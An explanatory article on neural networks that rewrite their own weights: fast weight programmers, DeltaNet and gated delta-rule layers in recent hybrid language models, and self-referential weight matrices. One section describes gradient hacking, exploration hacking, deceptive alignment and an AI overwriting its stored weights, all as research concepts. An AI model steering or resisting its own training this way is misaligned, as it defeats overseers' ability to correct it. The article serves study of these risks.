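# Neural networks that rewrite their own weights, and whether they can steer their own training

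## Weights, updates and the two loops of learning

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, usually adds a constant called a bias, then applies a simple function to the total and sends the result to the next layer. A weight is the strength of one connection. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as expressing the relative importance of inputs to the final output.

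Programmers usually store these strengths in grids called weight matrices, with one row for each receiving unit and one column for each sending unit. Suppose two sending units hold the numbers 1 and 2, and the matrix has the rows (3, 0.5) and (−1, 1). One receiving unit then gets 3×1 + 0.5×2 = 4, and the other gets −1×1 + 1×2 = 1. In symbols, the operation is y = Wx. A large language model repeats this operation with many matrices, which together have billions of entries. If the entries change, the same operations produce different outputs from the same inputs, which is why *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) calls the weight matrix the network's program.

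### Training from outside

Nobody writes these entries by hand. Engineers start from random values and let a separate training algorithm improve them. The algorithm needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones. Werbos (1990), in *Backpropagation Through Time*, sets out the usual procedure: run the network on the training examples, lower a weight if raising it would increase the error, raise it if that would reduce the error, and start again. The list of all these sensitivities, one per weight, is the gradient, and the procedure is gradient descent:

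θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η∇L(θ(k))

Here θ stands for all the trained weights, k counts training steps, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In a network with a single weight of 2, an input of 3 gives an output of 6. If the desired output is 9 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 4.5 and the gradient is (6 − 9) × 3 = −9. A learning rate of 0.05 moves the weight to 2.45 and the output to 7.35, and the loss drops to about 1.4. Training a large model repeats this step many times, updating billions of weights each time.

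An ordinary network has no influence on its update rule. Engineers choose the loss, the examples and the learning rate, which Werbos describes as a small constant picked ad hoc, and code outside the network does the subtraction. In *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, Schmidhuber (1993) called such procedures "hard-wired algorithms" and asked whether a network could instead run and improve its own.

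The update rule is fixed, but the gradient it uses depends on the network, because the algorithm evaluates that gradient at θ(k), the current weights. Two networks that make identical errors on the same examples can therefore get different corrections if they compute their outputs differently. This dependence is harmless in ordinary training, but gradient hacking would have to exploit it.

Engineers normally stop applying the rule when training ends. In conventional recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward, the weights then stay frozen. Only the activations, the temporary numbers held by the units, change from one input to the next (Irie and Gershman, 2025, *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*). Ordinary language models also keep the same weights while answering.

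### Updates inside the network

Some networks work differently. While they read a sequence, they also change part of their own weights:

W(t) = W(t−1) + ΔW

The letter t counts moments within one sequence, such as the successive words of a text, whereas k counted steps of training. The network computes ΔW from its current input. The weights W(t) are called fast weights, and those that only the training algorithm changes are called slow weights. Irie and Gershman describe the basic arrangement as two networks in one, where a slow network generates changes to the weights of a fast network at every step of the sequence. The change can simply add to what the fast weights hold, or it can correct what they hold, as the delta rule does by moving a stored value part of the way towards a new one.

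This gives two nested loops of learning. The outer loop is the training process outside the network, usually gradient descent, and it sets the slow weights and any starting values W(0). The inner loop is whatever changes inside the network while it handles one sequence, episode or task. A self-write is a weight change that the network itself computes in its forward pass, the ordinary run from input to output.

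A network can learn from its context in the inner loop without writing its own weight updates. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a language model that continues training while it reads. After each batch of text, it takes a gradient step on its error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). In their simplest version, the update is ΔW = −η∇ℓ, where ℓ is that prediction error. This changes the fast weights, but engineers fixed both the objective and the form of the update. In the matrix that Irie, Schlag and colleagues designed, by contrast, the network itself produces the content, location and step size of each write. The inner loop can also work without any weight changes. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a recurrent network whose inner learning algorithm runs in its activations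 and keeps working with every weight frozen.

### Learning to learn

A network with random slow weights writes useless values into its fast weights, and it must be trained to write useful ones. Meta-learning means training a system so that it learns well afterwards. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes it as an outer algorithm updating an inner one so that the model the inner algorithm learns does better on an outer objective, such as accuracy on new cases or speed of learning.

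In an image classification task, Irie, Schlag and colleagues draw five classes of picture at random and give them arbitrary labels. They show the network one or a few labelled examples of each class, then an unlabelled picture to classify. The classes and labels are redrawn for every episode, so memorising the labels doesn't help. The outer loop can only lower the loss by finding weights that make the network learn the new labels from the examples in each episode.

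Research traditions differ in how much data each loop learns from. In much of the older work, the inner loop learned from an entire dataset, so the outer loop needed many datasets, and millions of datasets are hard to gather. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) instead places the inner loop "one level below" regular training. The inner loop's dataset is a single sequence, and the outer loop is regular training on many sequences. Most self-rewriting language models have this structure, which is a large part of why engineers can train them at scale.

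To improve the writes, the outer loop has to work out how a write made early in a sequence affects later errors. The standard tool is backpropagation through time, which treats a network's successive steps as one long chain of calculations and works backwards from the errors to every earlier quantity that contributed to them. Werbos gives a small example of how indirect effects are counted. Let z₂ = 4z₁ and z₃ = 3z₁ + 5z₂. Raising z₁ by 1 raises z₃ by 3 directly and by 20 through z₂, so the total effect is 23. An algorithm that ignored the indirect path would calculate only 3.

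The same calculation works when one link in the chain is a weight change. Suppose a fast weight w starts at 0. The network reads the number 2 and writes c × 2 into w, where c is a slow weight. Later it reads the number 3 and outputs w × 3, or 6c. The outer loop differentiates through the inner update, meaning that it calculates how c affects the output by way of w. Here the output changes by 6 for each unit of c. If the desired output is 3, the outer loop brings c to 0.5 over repeated steps. It never sets w directly, but trains the slow weight that controls what the network writes there.

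Tandon and colleagues show how much this matters. Where the inner update is itself a gradient step, the outer loop has to compute gradients of gradients, and they compared two ways of choosing the starting weights W(0). One minimises the average loss that the model has while its weights are changing:

L(W(0)) = (1/T) Σ ℓₜ(W(t−1))

The second objective ignores the inner updates during training and minimises (1/T) Σ ℓₜ(W(0)), although the weights will change once the model is in use. The toy model was a language model without attention, the mechanism for looking back at earlier tokens, so it could remember earlier text only through its weight changes. With the second objective, updating the weights while reading made the model only slightly better than one that did not update. With the first, it came close to a model with full attention. Both versions used the same inner rule, and the gain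 came from starting weights that the outer loop had trained to suit that rule.

*Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) uses this method. It attaches a small set of adjustable weights to a frozen language model, trains them on a set of reasoning attempts for several gradient steps, and then has the model answer from the question alone. The outer loop differentiates through those steps to find good starting values for the adjustable weights. The main drawback of such training is its memory use. Irie and Gershman point out that a naive version must store every intermediate weight matrix for the backward pass, which can easily exceed a graphics processor's memory, so practical designs recompute the matrices or process the sequence in chunks.

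### Gradient hacking and self-steering

In meta-learning, the outer loop determines which inner learning is good. Researchers in AI safety have worried about the reverse, a network that steers the outer loop toward its own objective. The worry starts from a 2019 paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines a mesa-optimizer as a trained network that internally searches for options that score well on some objective, and stresses that this objective may differ from the training loss. A mesa-optimizer is deceptively aligned if it pursues the training objective only as a means to its own objective.

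In *Gradient hacking*, Hubinger (2019) gave that name to the possibility that a network might "purposefully act in ways which cause gradient descent to update it" in a particular direction. The post's example is a network that checks whether its objective is intact and fails badly if the objective has changed. Gradient descent estimates the effect of changing each weight while holding the others fixed, so any change to the objective would appear to raise the loss, and the algorithm would leave the objective alone. Hubinger did not test this argument with an experiment, and several readers doubted that the check would survive training.

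In *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples*, Ngo later reserved "gradient hacking" for exploiting gradient descent itself, and used "exploration hacking" for exploiting the way reinforcement learning assigns credit. For example, a model might avoid actions that it knows would earn reward, so that training never reinforces them. Ngo uses "credit hacking" to cover both, along with related tactics such as collusion between several models in training.

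All of these terms assume a model with knowledge of its training and, in Hubinger's case, a purpose. Most networks that rewrite their own weights have neither, so a more neutral term, self-steering, is useful. It means that a network's own computation determines what the network learns or keeps, whether or not this serves the outer loop's objective. A network that has learned to store the labels in an episode and ignore the noise is steering itself in a way that fully serves that objective, and a successful gradient hacker would also be steering itself. Self-steering is a matter of degree, since any network's current weights affect its next gradient. But ordinary training doesn't reward a network for how its current weights affect its future updates, whereas meta-learning does so for updates in the inner loop.

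### What a network might change

The easiest weights for a network to change are its temporary ones, W(t). Fast weight designs build in this ability, but the changes usually last only until the sequence ends. Even the matrix of Irie, Schlag and colleagues, which can modify every one of its entries, starts from a W(0) learned by gradient descent, and its rewriting alone does not change W(0).

Permanent weights are the values that persist from one run to the next. An ordinary network cannot write to them. It could if engineers saved W(t) at the end of each sequence and started the next from there, and the self-writes would then accumulate. An AI system could also overwrite its permanent weights if it got access to the computer that stores them. In the comments on the 2019 post, Hubinger was asked whether a gradient hacker needs to be able to change its own weights. He answered that it does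 not, and that a model doing so would perhaps be "just normal hacking".

The remaining target is the gradient that others compute for the network. In this case the network does not change any weights itself, but it affects the calculation through its outputs, how it arrives at them, or the data it helps to produce. It can affect the gradient through data without having any purpose. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) studies language models that train on their own output while running. The current weights generate a passage of text, an update rule written by engineers changes the weights based on that passage, and the changed weights help to generate the next passage.

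These targets are connected during meta-learning. A self-write changes W(t), which changes the errors later in the sequence. Those errors change ∇L and, after the next outer step, θ. A network that controls its temporary weights therefore already has some effect on its permanent ones. But the outer loop traces the same path backwards and weakens writing habits that raise the loss. Whether self-rewriting networks bear on gradient hacking depends on which effect is stronger. The questions are whether writing W(t) gives a network any control over θ or ∇L that an ordinary network lacks, and whether researchers who want to build a self-steering network, or study one safely, would do better to start from a design with built-in writing.

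## Fast weight programmers: one network writes the weights of another

The oldest trainable design of this kind pairs a slow network with a fast one. *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories* (Schmidhuber, 1992), which followed a first report in 1991, presented the pair as an alternative to recurrent networks. The fast network stores its memory of earlier inputs in the connections between units instead of in their activations. Connections far outnumber units, so 100 units that each feed 100 others have 10,000 weights between them. Schmidhuber suggested that a single weight may be enough to store something that would otherwise occupy a whole unit.

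Christoph von der Malsburg proposed fast-changing weights in 1981, and Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut trained a network with two sets of weights at two learning rates in 1987. But those networks did not learn which weight changes to make. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) credits the 1991 system as the first in which a network learned by gradient descent to compute rapid weight changes, for itself or for another network.

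### The outer-product write

If the fast network has a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a slow network that produced every change separately would need a million outputs at each step. Schmidhuber's slow network could instead produce two vectors (lists of numbers) with 1,000 entries each. Multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other gives a change for each weight in the matrix. This grid of changes is called the outer product of the two vectors, written v ⊗ k.

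In today's notation, the network does the following with each input x(t):

k(t) = W_K x(t), v(t) = W_V x(t), q(t) = W_Q x(t)

W(t) = W(t−1) + v(t) ⊗ k(t)

y(t) = W(t) q(t)

k now stands for a key instead of the training step number. The key is the address to write to, the value v is the content to store there, and the query q is the address to read from. W_K, W_V and W_Q are slow weights, and the fast weight matrix W(t) starts at zero.

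Suppose the first input produces the key (0, 1) and the value (2, 5). The write sets the matrix's rows to (0, 2) and (0, 5). A second input with the key (1, 0) and the value (4, −1) changes the rows to (4, 2) and (−1, 5). The query (0, 1) now returns (2, 5), and the query (1, 0) returns (4, −1), so the same four weights store both associations. A query between the two keys, such as (0.6, 0.8), returns a blend of both values, (4, 3.4).

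The 1992 version differed in two details. It had no separate query, so the fast network applied its weights directly to x(t). It also passed the whole matrix through an activation function after each write.

### Linear attention is the same calculation

Attention in a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, also computes a key, a value and a query for each token, but it keeps all the keys and values in a list that grows with the text. To read from the list, it takes the dot product of the current query with every stored key, multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the output is the average of the values, weighted by these shares.

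Schlag and colleagues show what happens without softmax. The output is then a plain sum, and its terms can change places:

y(t) = Σ v(j) (k(j) · q(t)) = (Σ v(j) ⊗ k(j)) q(t) = W(t) q(t)

The first expression is attention, which scores every earlier key against the query and adds up the values, weighted by those scores. The last is the fast weight network, which has already added the outer products into one matrix and only has to multiply it by the query. With the numbers above, the query (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.8 against the first key and 0.6 against the second, so attention gives 0.8 × (2, 5) + 0.6 × (4, −1), which is again (4, 3.4).

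Softmax prevents this regrouping because it compares all the scores with one another before any value enters the sum. In 2020 Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues replaced it with a function φ that acts on each key and each query separately. The resulting linear transformer is a fast weight programmer with an extra running total that keeps the output in scale. Its computation per token stays constant as the text gets longer, while that of ordinary attention grows, but it is less accurate. Irie and Gershman explain that softmax allows sharp retrieval from a long list, and that without it even an endlessly growing list is no more powerful than a fast weight matrix of fixed size.

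The equivalence also limits what one can conclude from the phrase "rewrites its own weights". An engineer who runs such a model as attention would say that it stores activations and changes no weights, while one who runs it as a fast weight programmer would say that its weights change at every token. The outputs are identical, so any special power of self-writing has to come from what the network can compute, not from whether the numbers are called weights or activations.

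### The delta rule

An additive write never removes anything. Two keys interfere unless they are at right angles, and a 64-dimensional space has room for only 64 keys that are all at right angles to one another. Schlag and colleagues tested this limit by training models to store key-value pairs and then return the value for a given key. Linear attention with 64-dimensional keys began to make errors at about 60 pairs, while softmax attention had trouble only beyond 500.

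They therefore gave the network a write that corrects what is already there. The resulting model, DeltaNet, adds a reading step and a learning rate:

v̄(t) = W(t−1) k(t)

β(t) = σ(w_β · x(t))

W(t) = W(t−1) + β(t) (v(t) − v̄(t)) ⊗ k(t)

y(t) = W(t) q(t)

The first line looks up v̄, the value that the memory currently returns for the new key. The second computes β, the write strength, from the current input. Here w_β is another set of slow weights, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The third line writes only the difference between the new value and the old one, scaled by β, and the last reads the output as before. (The full model also passes keys and queries through φ and normalises them.)

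Suppose a key of length 1 currently returns 3, and the network writes 5 under it with β = 0.5. The delta rule adds half the difference between 5 and 3, so the key now returns 4. An additive rule with the same rate would add half of 5 and return 5.5, and the original additive rule, which has no rate, would return 8. If the network repeats the write, the delta rule moves the value to 4.5 and then ever closer to 5. The scaled additive rule moves it to 8, then 10.5, and keeps adding 2.5 with each write.

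The length of the key matters too. With a one-dimensional key of 2 and a fast weight of 1.5, the memory also returns 3, but the same write raises the weight to 3.5 and the returned value to 7, well past the target. These models normalise their keys to prevent this. In Schlag and colleagues' language experiments, models without normalisation diverged.

The network ignores the input when β = 0 and replaces the old value completely when β = 1. Because the network computes β for every token, DeltaNet is a modest but clear case of self-steering.

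To compare the rules, Schlag and colleagues built a task in which keys were given new values several times in a sequence, and the model had to return the latest value for a key. The additive rule failed and the delta rule did best. They then trained language models with about 90 million parameters on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that would be as hard to predict from, so lower is better. The additive linear transformer scored 33.0, the same model with the delta rule scored 31.5, and an ordinary transformer scored 29.6.

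In a further test, the fast weights carried over from one stretch of text to the next instead of being cleared. The additive model broke down, with a perplexity above 260, while DeltaNet improved to 29.4, so fast weights that persist for longer evidently need a way to erase what they store. Transformer-XL, a transformer that keeps a memory of earlier segments, did better than DeltaNet, at 27.4, but with about 16 times as much stored state.

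### A loss inside the forward pass

Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published the delta rule in 1960 as a method for training networks from outside. DeltaNet runs it inside the forward pass, and Irie and Gershman write out the loss that it reduces there:

ℓ(W) = ½ ‖v(t) − W k(t)‖²

This is half the squared error of the fast network when its input is the key and its target output is the value. The gradient with respect to W is −(v − Wk) ⊗ k, so a gradient descent step of size β is the same as DeltaNet's write. In the example, the loss falls from ½ × 2² = 2 to ½ × 1² = 0.5. DeltaNet in effect trains a small linear model as it reads, and the slow network supplies the training input, the label and the learning rate.

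The additive rule is also a step of gradient descent, on the loss −v · (Wk) with a fixed learning rate of 1. This loss has no minimum, because larger weights in the right direction always lower it, which is why the additive memory in the example kept growing.

In test-time training layers, engineers choose this inner loss first and place an optimizer inside the layer to reduce it, instead of choosing an update rule and working out afterwards what it minimises. Irie and Gershman count the Titans family and MesaNet among these models. MesaNet, a 2025 design, computes its output by solving for the best fast weights. With an explicit loss, the optimizer can take several steps per input, or the fast network can have more than one layer.

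The source of the labels varies between designs. In the model of Tandon and colleagues, which learned by predicting the next token, the labels came from the text. In a delta-rule layer, the slow network computes both v and k, so the label is whatever the outer loop has trained it to produce. Such a network has more control over what its fast weights learn, although engineers still fix the form of the loss.

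Even the form of the loss can be misleading about what the network is learning. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that with the right slow weights, the purely additive rule carries out gradient descent on an outside task. In the construction, as Irie and Gershman explain it, the network reads examples that each contain an input z and the correct output f(z). The slow weights pick out z as the key and compute the error of a starting model as the value, so the fast matrix adds up error times input, which is the gradient for linear regression. If f(z) = 2z, the starting weight is 0, and the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the sum is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. A learning rate of 0.2 turns this into a weight of 2, so the network predicts 6 for a new input of 3.

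Irie and Gershman connect this to the mesa-optimization that Hubinger and colleagues described. The objective of a delta-rule layer is visible in its equations. In von Oswald's construction, however, the architecture contains only an additive write, and the regression objective is in the values of the slow weights. Von Oswald and colleagues set those values by hand, but gradient descent can also set slow weights, and training provides no explanation of what they do.

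### Delta-rule layers in large language models

Each delta write depends on what earlier writes left in the memory, which seems to force a computer to handle tokens one at a time. In 2024 Songlin Yang and colleagues found a way to train DeltaNet in parallel across a sequence. They followed it with Gated DeltaNet, which lets the whole memory fade a little before each correction:

W̃ = α(t) W(t−1)

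W(t) = W̃ + β(t) (v(t) − W̃ k(t)) ⊗ k(t)

The decay α lies between 0 and 1, and the slow weights compute it from the current input, as they do β. With α = 0.9, the stored 3 fades to 2.7, and a write of 5 at half strength brings it to 3.85. Every other association in the matrix also shrinks by a tenth. The delta term can correct one association precisely, and the decay can clear out many at once, for example when a text changes subject.

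Alibaba's Qwen team used Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3-Next in 2025 and kept it in Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model released in February 2026 (Hugging Face, *Qwen3.5*, 2026). At the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced a variant called Kimi Delta Attention in *Kimi Linear* (2025). Kimi (2026) then announced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model built on the same layers. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, calls K3 essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear and lists GLM-5.3-Flash as another model with these layers. *Olmo Hybrid*, by Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an open model that the Allen Institute for AI trained to test the idea. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes the Qwen team's latest design.

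All of these models are hybrids that keep some attention layers. The layer counts in the table come from the developers' documents where available, and otherwise from Raschka's notes, including *hybrid attention* and the *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

| Model | Delta-rule layers | Attention layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear (2025) | 20 | 7 | Raschka |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (February 2026) | 45 | 15 | Raschka |
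| Olmo Hybrid 7B (2026) | 3 in every 4 | 1 in every 4 | Merrill and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 69 | 24 | Kimi |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (August 2026) | 3 in every 4 | 1 in every 4 | *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 48 | 16 | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 69 | 24 | Raschka |

The Granite and Nemotron hybrids use Mamba layers instead of delta-rule layers, according to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*. Irie and Gershman classify Mamba2 as a fast weight programmer too. Its update decays the existing fast weights and adds new content, but lacks the delta rule's correction.

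Developers adopted these layers largely to save memory. A Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid needs about 1 MiB per sequence regardless of length, while a standard multi-head attention layer in a comparable configuration needs 512 MiB at 32,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues cut the memory for stored keys and values by up to 75 percent and generated text up to six times as fast at a context of a million tokens. These models keep some attention layers because a fixed-size memory cannot reproduce every earlier token exactly, the same capacity limit described in 2021 but at a larger scale.

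The hybrids also score better on most tests. The Qwen team trained three versions of a 28-layer model with 25 billion parameters, each on 480 billion tokens. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the version with Gated DeltaNet scored 53.8 percent, compared with 49.9 for full attention and 51.2 for a hybrid whose other layers could attend only 128 tokens back. It scored lower than full attention on one coding benchmark, and the team cautions that the comparison doesn't isolate which component produced the gains. Merrill and colleagues built a model similar to the earlier Olmo 3, but with Gated DeltaNet in place of the limited-window attention layers. It matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with 49 percent fewer training tokens. When both models used the same method to extend their context, it scored 76.9 on a test of retrieval from 64,000-token texts, compared with 70.9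 for Olmo 3. These results make self-writing layers a practical choice for large models, though none of the experiments examined what the layers wrote or why.

### What the newer rules change

Gated DeltaNet shrinks the whole matrix by one factor, while Kimi Delta Attention gives each dimension of the key its own decay factor, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains. Suppose the earlier matrix, with rows (4, 2) and (−1, 5), has decay factors of 1 and 0.5. The first column stays the same and the second halves, so the key (1, 0) still returns (4, −1), while (0, 1) now returns (1, 2.5). If all the factors are equal, the rule reduces to Gated DeltaNet.

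The correction in Kimi's rule still uses a single strength, β, for both erasing the old value and writing the new one. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), by NVIDIA researchers, gives each operation its own strength. A layer could then erase the old 3 completely and write the new 5 at half strength, leaving 2.5, which no single β between 0 and 1 can produce.

Olmo Hybrid doubles the strength of the erasing term, so it ranges from 0 to 2. A strength of 1 removes the old value, and a strength close to 2 reverses its sign, turning a stored 3 into nearly −3. A value that flips with each relevant input can track whether a switch is on or off. Merrill and colleagues adopted the wider range because it lets the layer solve state-tracking problems, which require following a sequence of changes step by step and which transformers cannot express. They note that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 do not use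 it.

### The slow network stays the same

The writes in all of these variants are flexible. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) points out that DeltaNet's writes, unlike those of linear transformers, depend on what the memory already holds, because the rule subtracts the old value. They can also depend on the whole preceding text. The write strength in a layer depends only on that layer's current input, but Schlag and colleagues observe that above the first layer, this input already carries information from earlier tokens. A fast weight change in one layer can therefore alter what the next layer writes.

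But the function that turns a layer's input into keys, values and write strengths does not change. If w_β assigns a low write strength to an input, it will assign the same strength to that input a million tokens later. The fast weights typically start at zero for every new sequence, as Irie and colleagues note, so in normal use all lasting learning is in the slow weights.

Only the outer loop changes those weights. In the example, where the memory holds 3 and the new value is 5, a later query returns 3 + 2β, which is 4 when β = 0.5. If the correct answer is 5, half the squared error has a gradient of −2 with respect to β, and the outer loop adjusts w_β to write more strongly on such inputs. If the correct answer is 3, the gradient is +2 and the outer loop makes the write weaker.

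The size of this gradient depends on the gap between the new value and the stored one. If earlier writes had put 5 in the memory, the gap would be zero and β would receive no gradient from this write. The fast weights therefore affect the training of the slow network, which determines every write but cannot write to its own weights. Schmidhuber's self-referential weight matrix of 1993 removes the separation between slow and fast networks by making one matrix produce the changes to all its own entries.

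## The self-referential weight matrix of 1993 and its 2022 successor

A network that changes all of its own weights cannot have a separate output unit for each one, because it has far more connections than units, and every added output unit brings new connections that would need output units too. Schmidhuber (1993), in *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels*, instead gave every connection a short binary address, like a location in a computer's memory. The network outputs an address and then reads or changes the weight at that address.

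### Reading and writing by address

Apart from a few special units, the design is a standard recurrent network in which every unit, including the inputs, connects to every non-input unit. A network with 28 input units and 100 others therefore has 128 × 100 = 12,800 connections. Each connection can have its own 14-digit binary address, because 14 binary digits allow 16,384 combinations.

The network reads a weight through its analysing units, whose activations specify the weight's address. In this case there are 14, one for each digit of the address. One step later, the weight at that address appears as the activation of an input unit called val, so the network can use it like any other input. Fourteen modifying units specify the address of a weight to change, and one more output unit, Δ, sets the size and sign of the change. The network receives its errors through input units called eval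 units. Each holds the difference between the desired and actual value of one output at the previous step, or zero if that output had no target.

Schmidhuber writes the reading and writing steps as:

val(t+1) = Σ g(‖ana(t) − adr(w_ij)‖²) w_ij(t)

w_ij(t+1) = w_ij(t) + Δ(t) g(‖adr(w_ij) − mod(t)‖²)

Here w_ij is the weight from unit j to unit i, adr(w_ij) is its address, and ana and mod are the activations of the analysing and modifying units. The function g turns the squared distance between two addresses into a number between 0 and 1. Since g is 1 when the addresses match and almost 0 when they differ significantly, the sum in the first line picks out a single weight.

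Suppose four connections have the addresses 00, 01, 10 and 11 and the weights 0.3, −1.2, 0.8 and 2. If the analysing units output (1, 0), val becomes 0.8. If they output (0.9, 0.1), the squared distance to the address 10 is 0.02, so val is still close to 0.8. If the modifying units output (0, 1) and Δ is 0.5, the second weight rises from −1.2 to −0.7.

The addresses cover every connection, including those that lead to the modifying units. By changing one of these, the network changes which weights it will modify later. Schmidhuber concludes that an algorithm running on this network could change itself, the way it changes itself, and so on, limited in theory only by time and storage. He reasons that a recurrent network can imitate the logic circuits of a conventional computer. It could therefore compute any computable function that takes weights and errors and returns weight changes, if it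 has enough units and each input stays in place for enough steps.

With a narrow g, the network changes one weight at a time, so rewriting all 12,800 would take 12,800 steps. Schmidhuber notes that one could easily devise schemes that change several weights at once.

### Training the starting weights

The weights start out random, and an outer loop improves their starting values by gradient descent after each training sequence:

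w_ab(1) ← w_ab(1) − η ∂E/∂w_ab(1)

E is the total squared error over the whole sequence, and w_ab(1) is any weight's value at the first step. The outer loop adjusts only these starting values, which requires computing how every weight at every later step depends on every starting weight. For the network with 12,800 connections, the algorithm has to update a table of 12,800² (about 164 million) of these sensitivities at every time step. Storage grows with the square of the number of connections, and computation grows slightly faster.

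Schmidhuber names this as one disadvantage of the method. The other is that the error surface has many local minima, where no small change to the starting weights reduces the error, although better settings exist elsewhere. The function g probably makes those better settings harder to find. Its narrow peak keeps a write from affecting neighbouring addresses, but g is flat away from the peak, so when the network writes to the wrong address, the gradient contains almost no information about where the right one is.

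Schmidhuber ran no experiments with this design. He called it a thought experiment, meant to show that such algorithms are possible, not that they are efficient.

The network cannot change the outer loop, which always favours starting weights that lead to lower error. Schmidhuber writes that "we may not allow the system to change this basic rule of the game." The network may modify its weights in ways quite unlike gradient descent, but the outer loop reinforces such modifications only if they reduce E.

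The modifications also don't last. After each sequence, the outer loop discards the final weight matrix and returns to the starting weights, slightly adjusted. Schmidhuber considered this a major weakness and suggested instead testing the final matrix against the best one so far and keeping whichever did better. He pointed out that this would in effect let the system change its own starting weights. Self-writes that passed the test could then become permanent without going through a gradient.

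### From addresses to keys

Irie and colleagues found few if any practical studies of such networks in the three decades that followed. In slides for their 2022 conference talk, they call the original method "address based" and say theirs instead uses associations between keys and values, as in fast weight programmers. Schmidhuber had considered something similar in 1993, when he compared his network with the brain. He remarked that he could not tell each of his synapses to take a certain value, but seemed able to affect them indirectly by creating "keys" and "entries" to associate with each other.

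The new design starts from DeltaNet, but Irie and colleagues give the jobs of its slow and fast matrices to a single matrix W. Some of its rows produce the layer's output y, and the others produce a key k, a query q and a number b that sets the write strength:

y(t), k(t), q(t), b(t) = W(t−1) φ(x(t))

v̄(t) = W(t−1) φ(k(t))

v(t) = W(t−1) φ(q(t))

W(t) = W(t−1) + σ(b(t)) (v(t) − v̄(t)) ⊗ φ(k(t))

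Here φ is the softmax function, and σ is the sigmoid, as before. The last line is the delta rule, with v̄ as the old value and v as the new one.

The main difference from DeltaNet is in the third line. DeltaNet computes the new value with slow weights and uses the query to read the output. The 2022 model produces the output directly from the input and uses the query to read the new value from the matrix itself. Irie and colleagues call k the modifier-key and q the analyser-query, after the 1993 units that changed and read weights.

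Both v and v̄ have one entry for every row of the matrix, so a single write changes the rows that produce keys, queries and write strengths along with those that produce the output. A small case shows the effect. Suppose the input has two entries, the output has one, and φ leaves its input unchanged. The matrix then has six rows and two columns:

| Row produces | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
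| Output y | 3 | 5 |
| Key k, first entry | 0 | 1 |
| Key k, second entry | 1 | 0 |
| Query q, first entry | 1 | 0 |
| Query q, second entry | 0 | 1 |
| Strength b | 0 | 2 |

The input (1, 0) selects the first column, so the layer outputs 3 and produces the key (0, 1), the query (1, 0) and b = 0, which gives a write strength of 0.5. The key looks up the second column as the old value, and the query the first column as the new value. The write moves the second column halfway towards the first, to 4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

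Before this write, the input (0, 1) would have produced an output of 5, the key (1, 0) and a write strength of σ(2), or about 0.88. Now it produces an output of 4, the key (0.5, 0.5) and a write strength of about 0.73. The first input has changed the layer's output for the second input, along with the key and strength of the write that the second input will cause. In DeltaNet, the same input to a layer always produces the same key and strength.

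The equations also limit what the matrix can write. Each new value is one that the matrix already returns for some query, so the layer can only blend and rearrange what the matrix contains. A matrix of zeros would stay at zero, so the starting matrix W(0) matters more in this design than in DeltaNet, where the fast weights normally start at zero and later updates change them.

Irie and colleagues made two practical changes. They replaced the matrix's single write strength with four, one each for the rows that produce outputs, queries, keys and write strengths. A layer can then revise its outputs quickly while barely changing how it writes, or the reverse. They also divided each layer into several smaller self-referential matrices, called heads, each handling one part of the input, which reduces the number of trained weights. In one set of image experiments, the best self-referential model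 had 3.6 million trained weights, compared with 5.5 million for the best DeltaNet.

### Where the regress ends

If a slow network programs a fast one, another network could program the slow one. The DeltaDelta Net, a 2021 design by several of the same researchers, added a second fast weight programmer to change DeltaNet's slow weights. But the new programmer's own weights were fixed, and if a third programmer changed those, its weights would be fixed instead. Irie and colleagues observe that this hierarchy has no end, and they collapse all its levels into one matrix.

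The regress then goes back through time instead. Each matrix W(t−1) produces the changes that lead to the next matrix, W(t), and the chain starts at W(0). Gradient descent produces W(0), which is the only part of the layer that it trains. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), which uses the same layer, states that W(0) "encodes the seed self-modification algorithm".

The 2022 matrix can change itself only through delta-rule writes with a strength between 0 and 1. It cannot replace the delta rule with another rule, whereas the 1993 network could in principle have run any algorithm it had room for. The matrix is also only part of the network. In the experiments, it replaced attention in a transformer or served as a memory module in a game-playing agent, and the layers that process images kept ordinary weights. Irie and colleagues say that it could in principle replace any weight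 matrix, but convolutional layers, the usual kind for images, would need specially written code.

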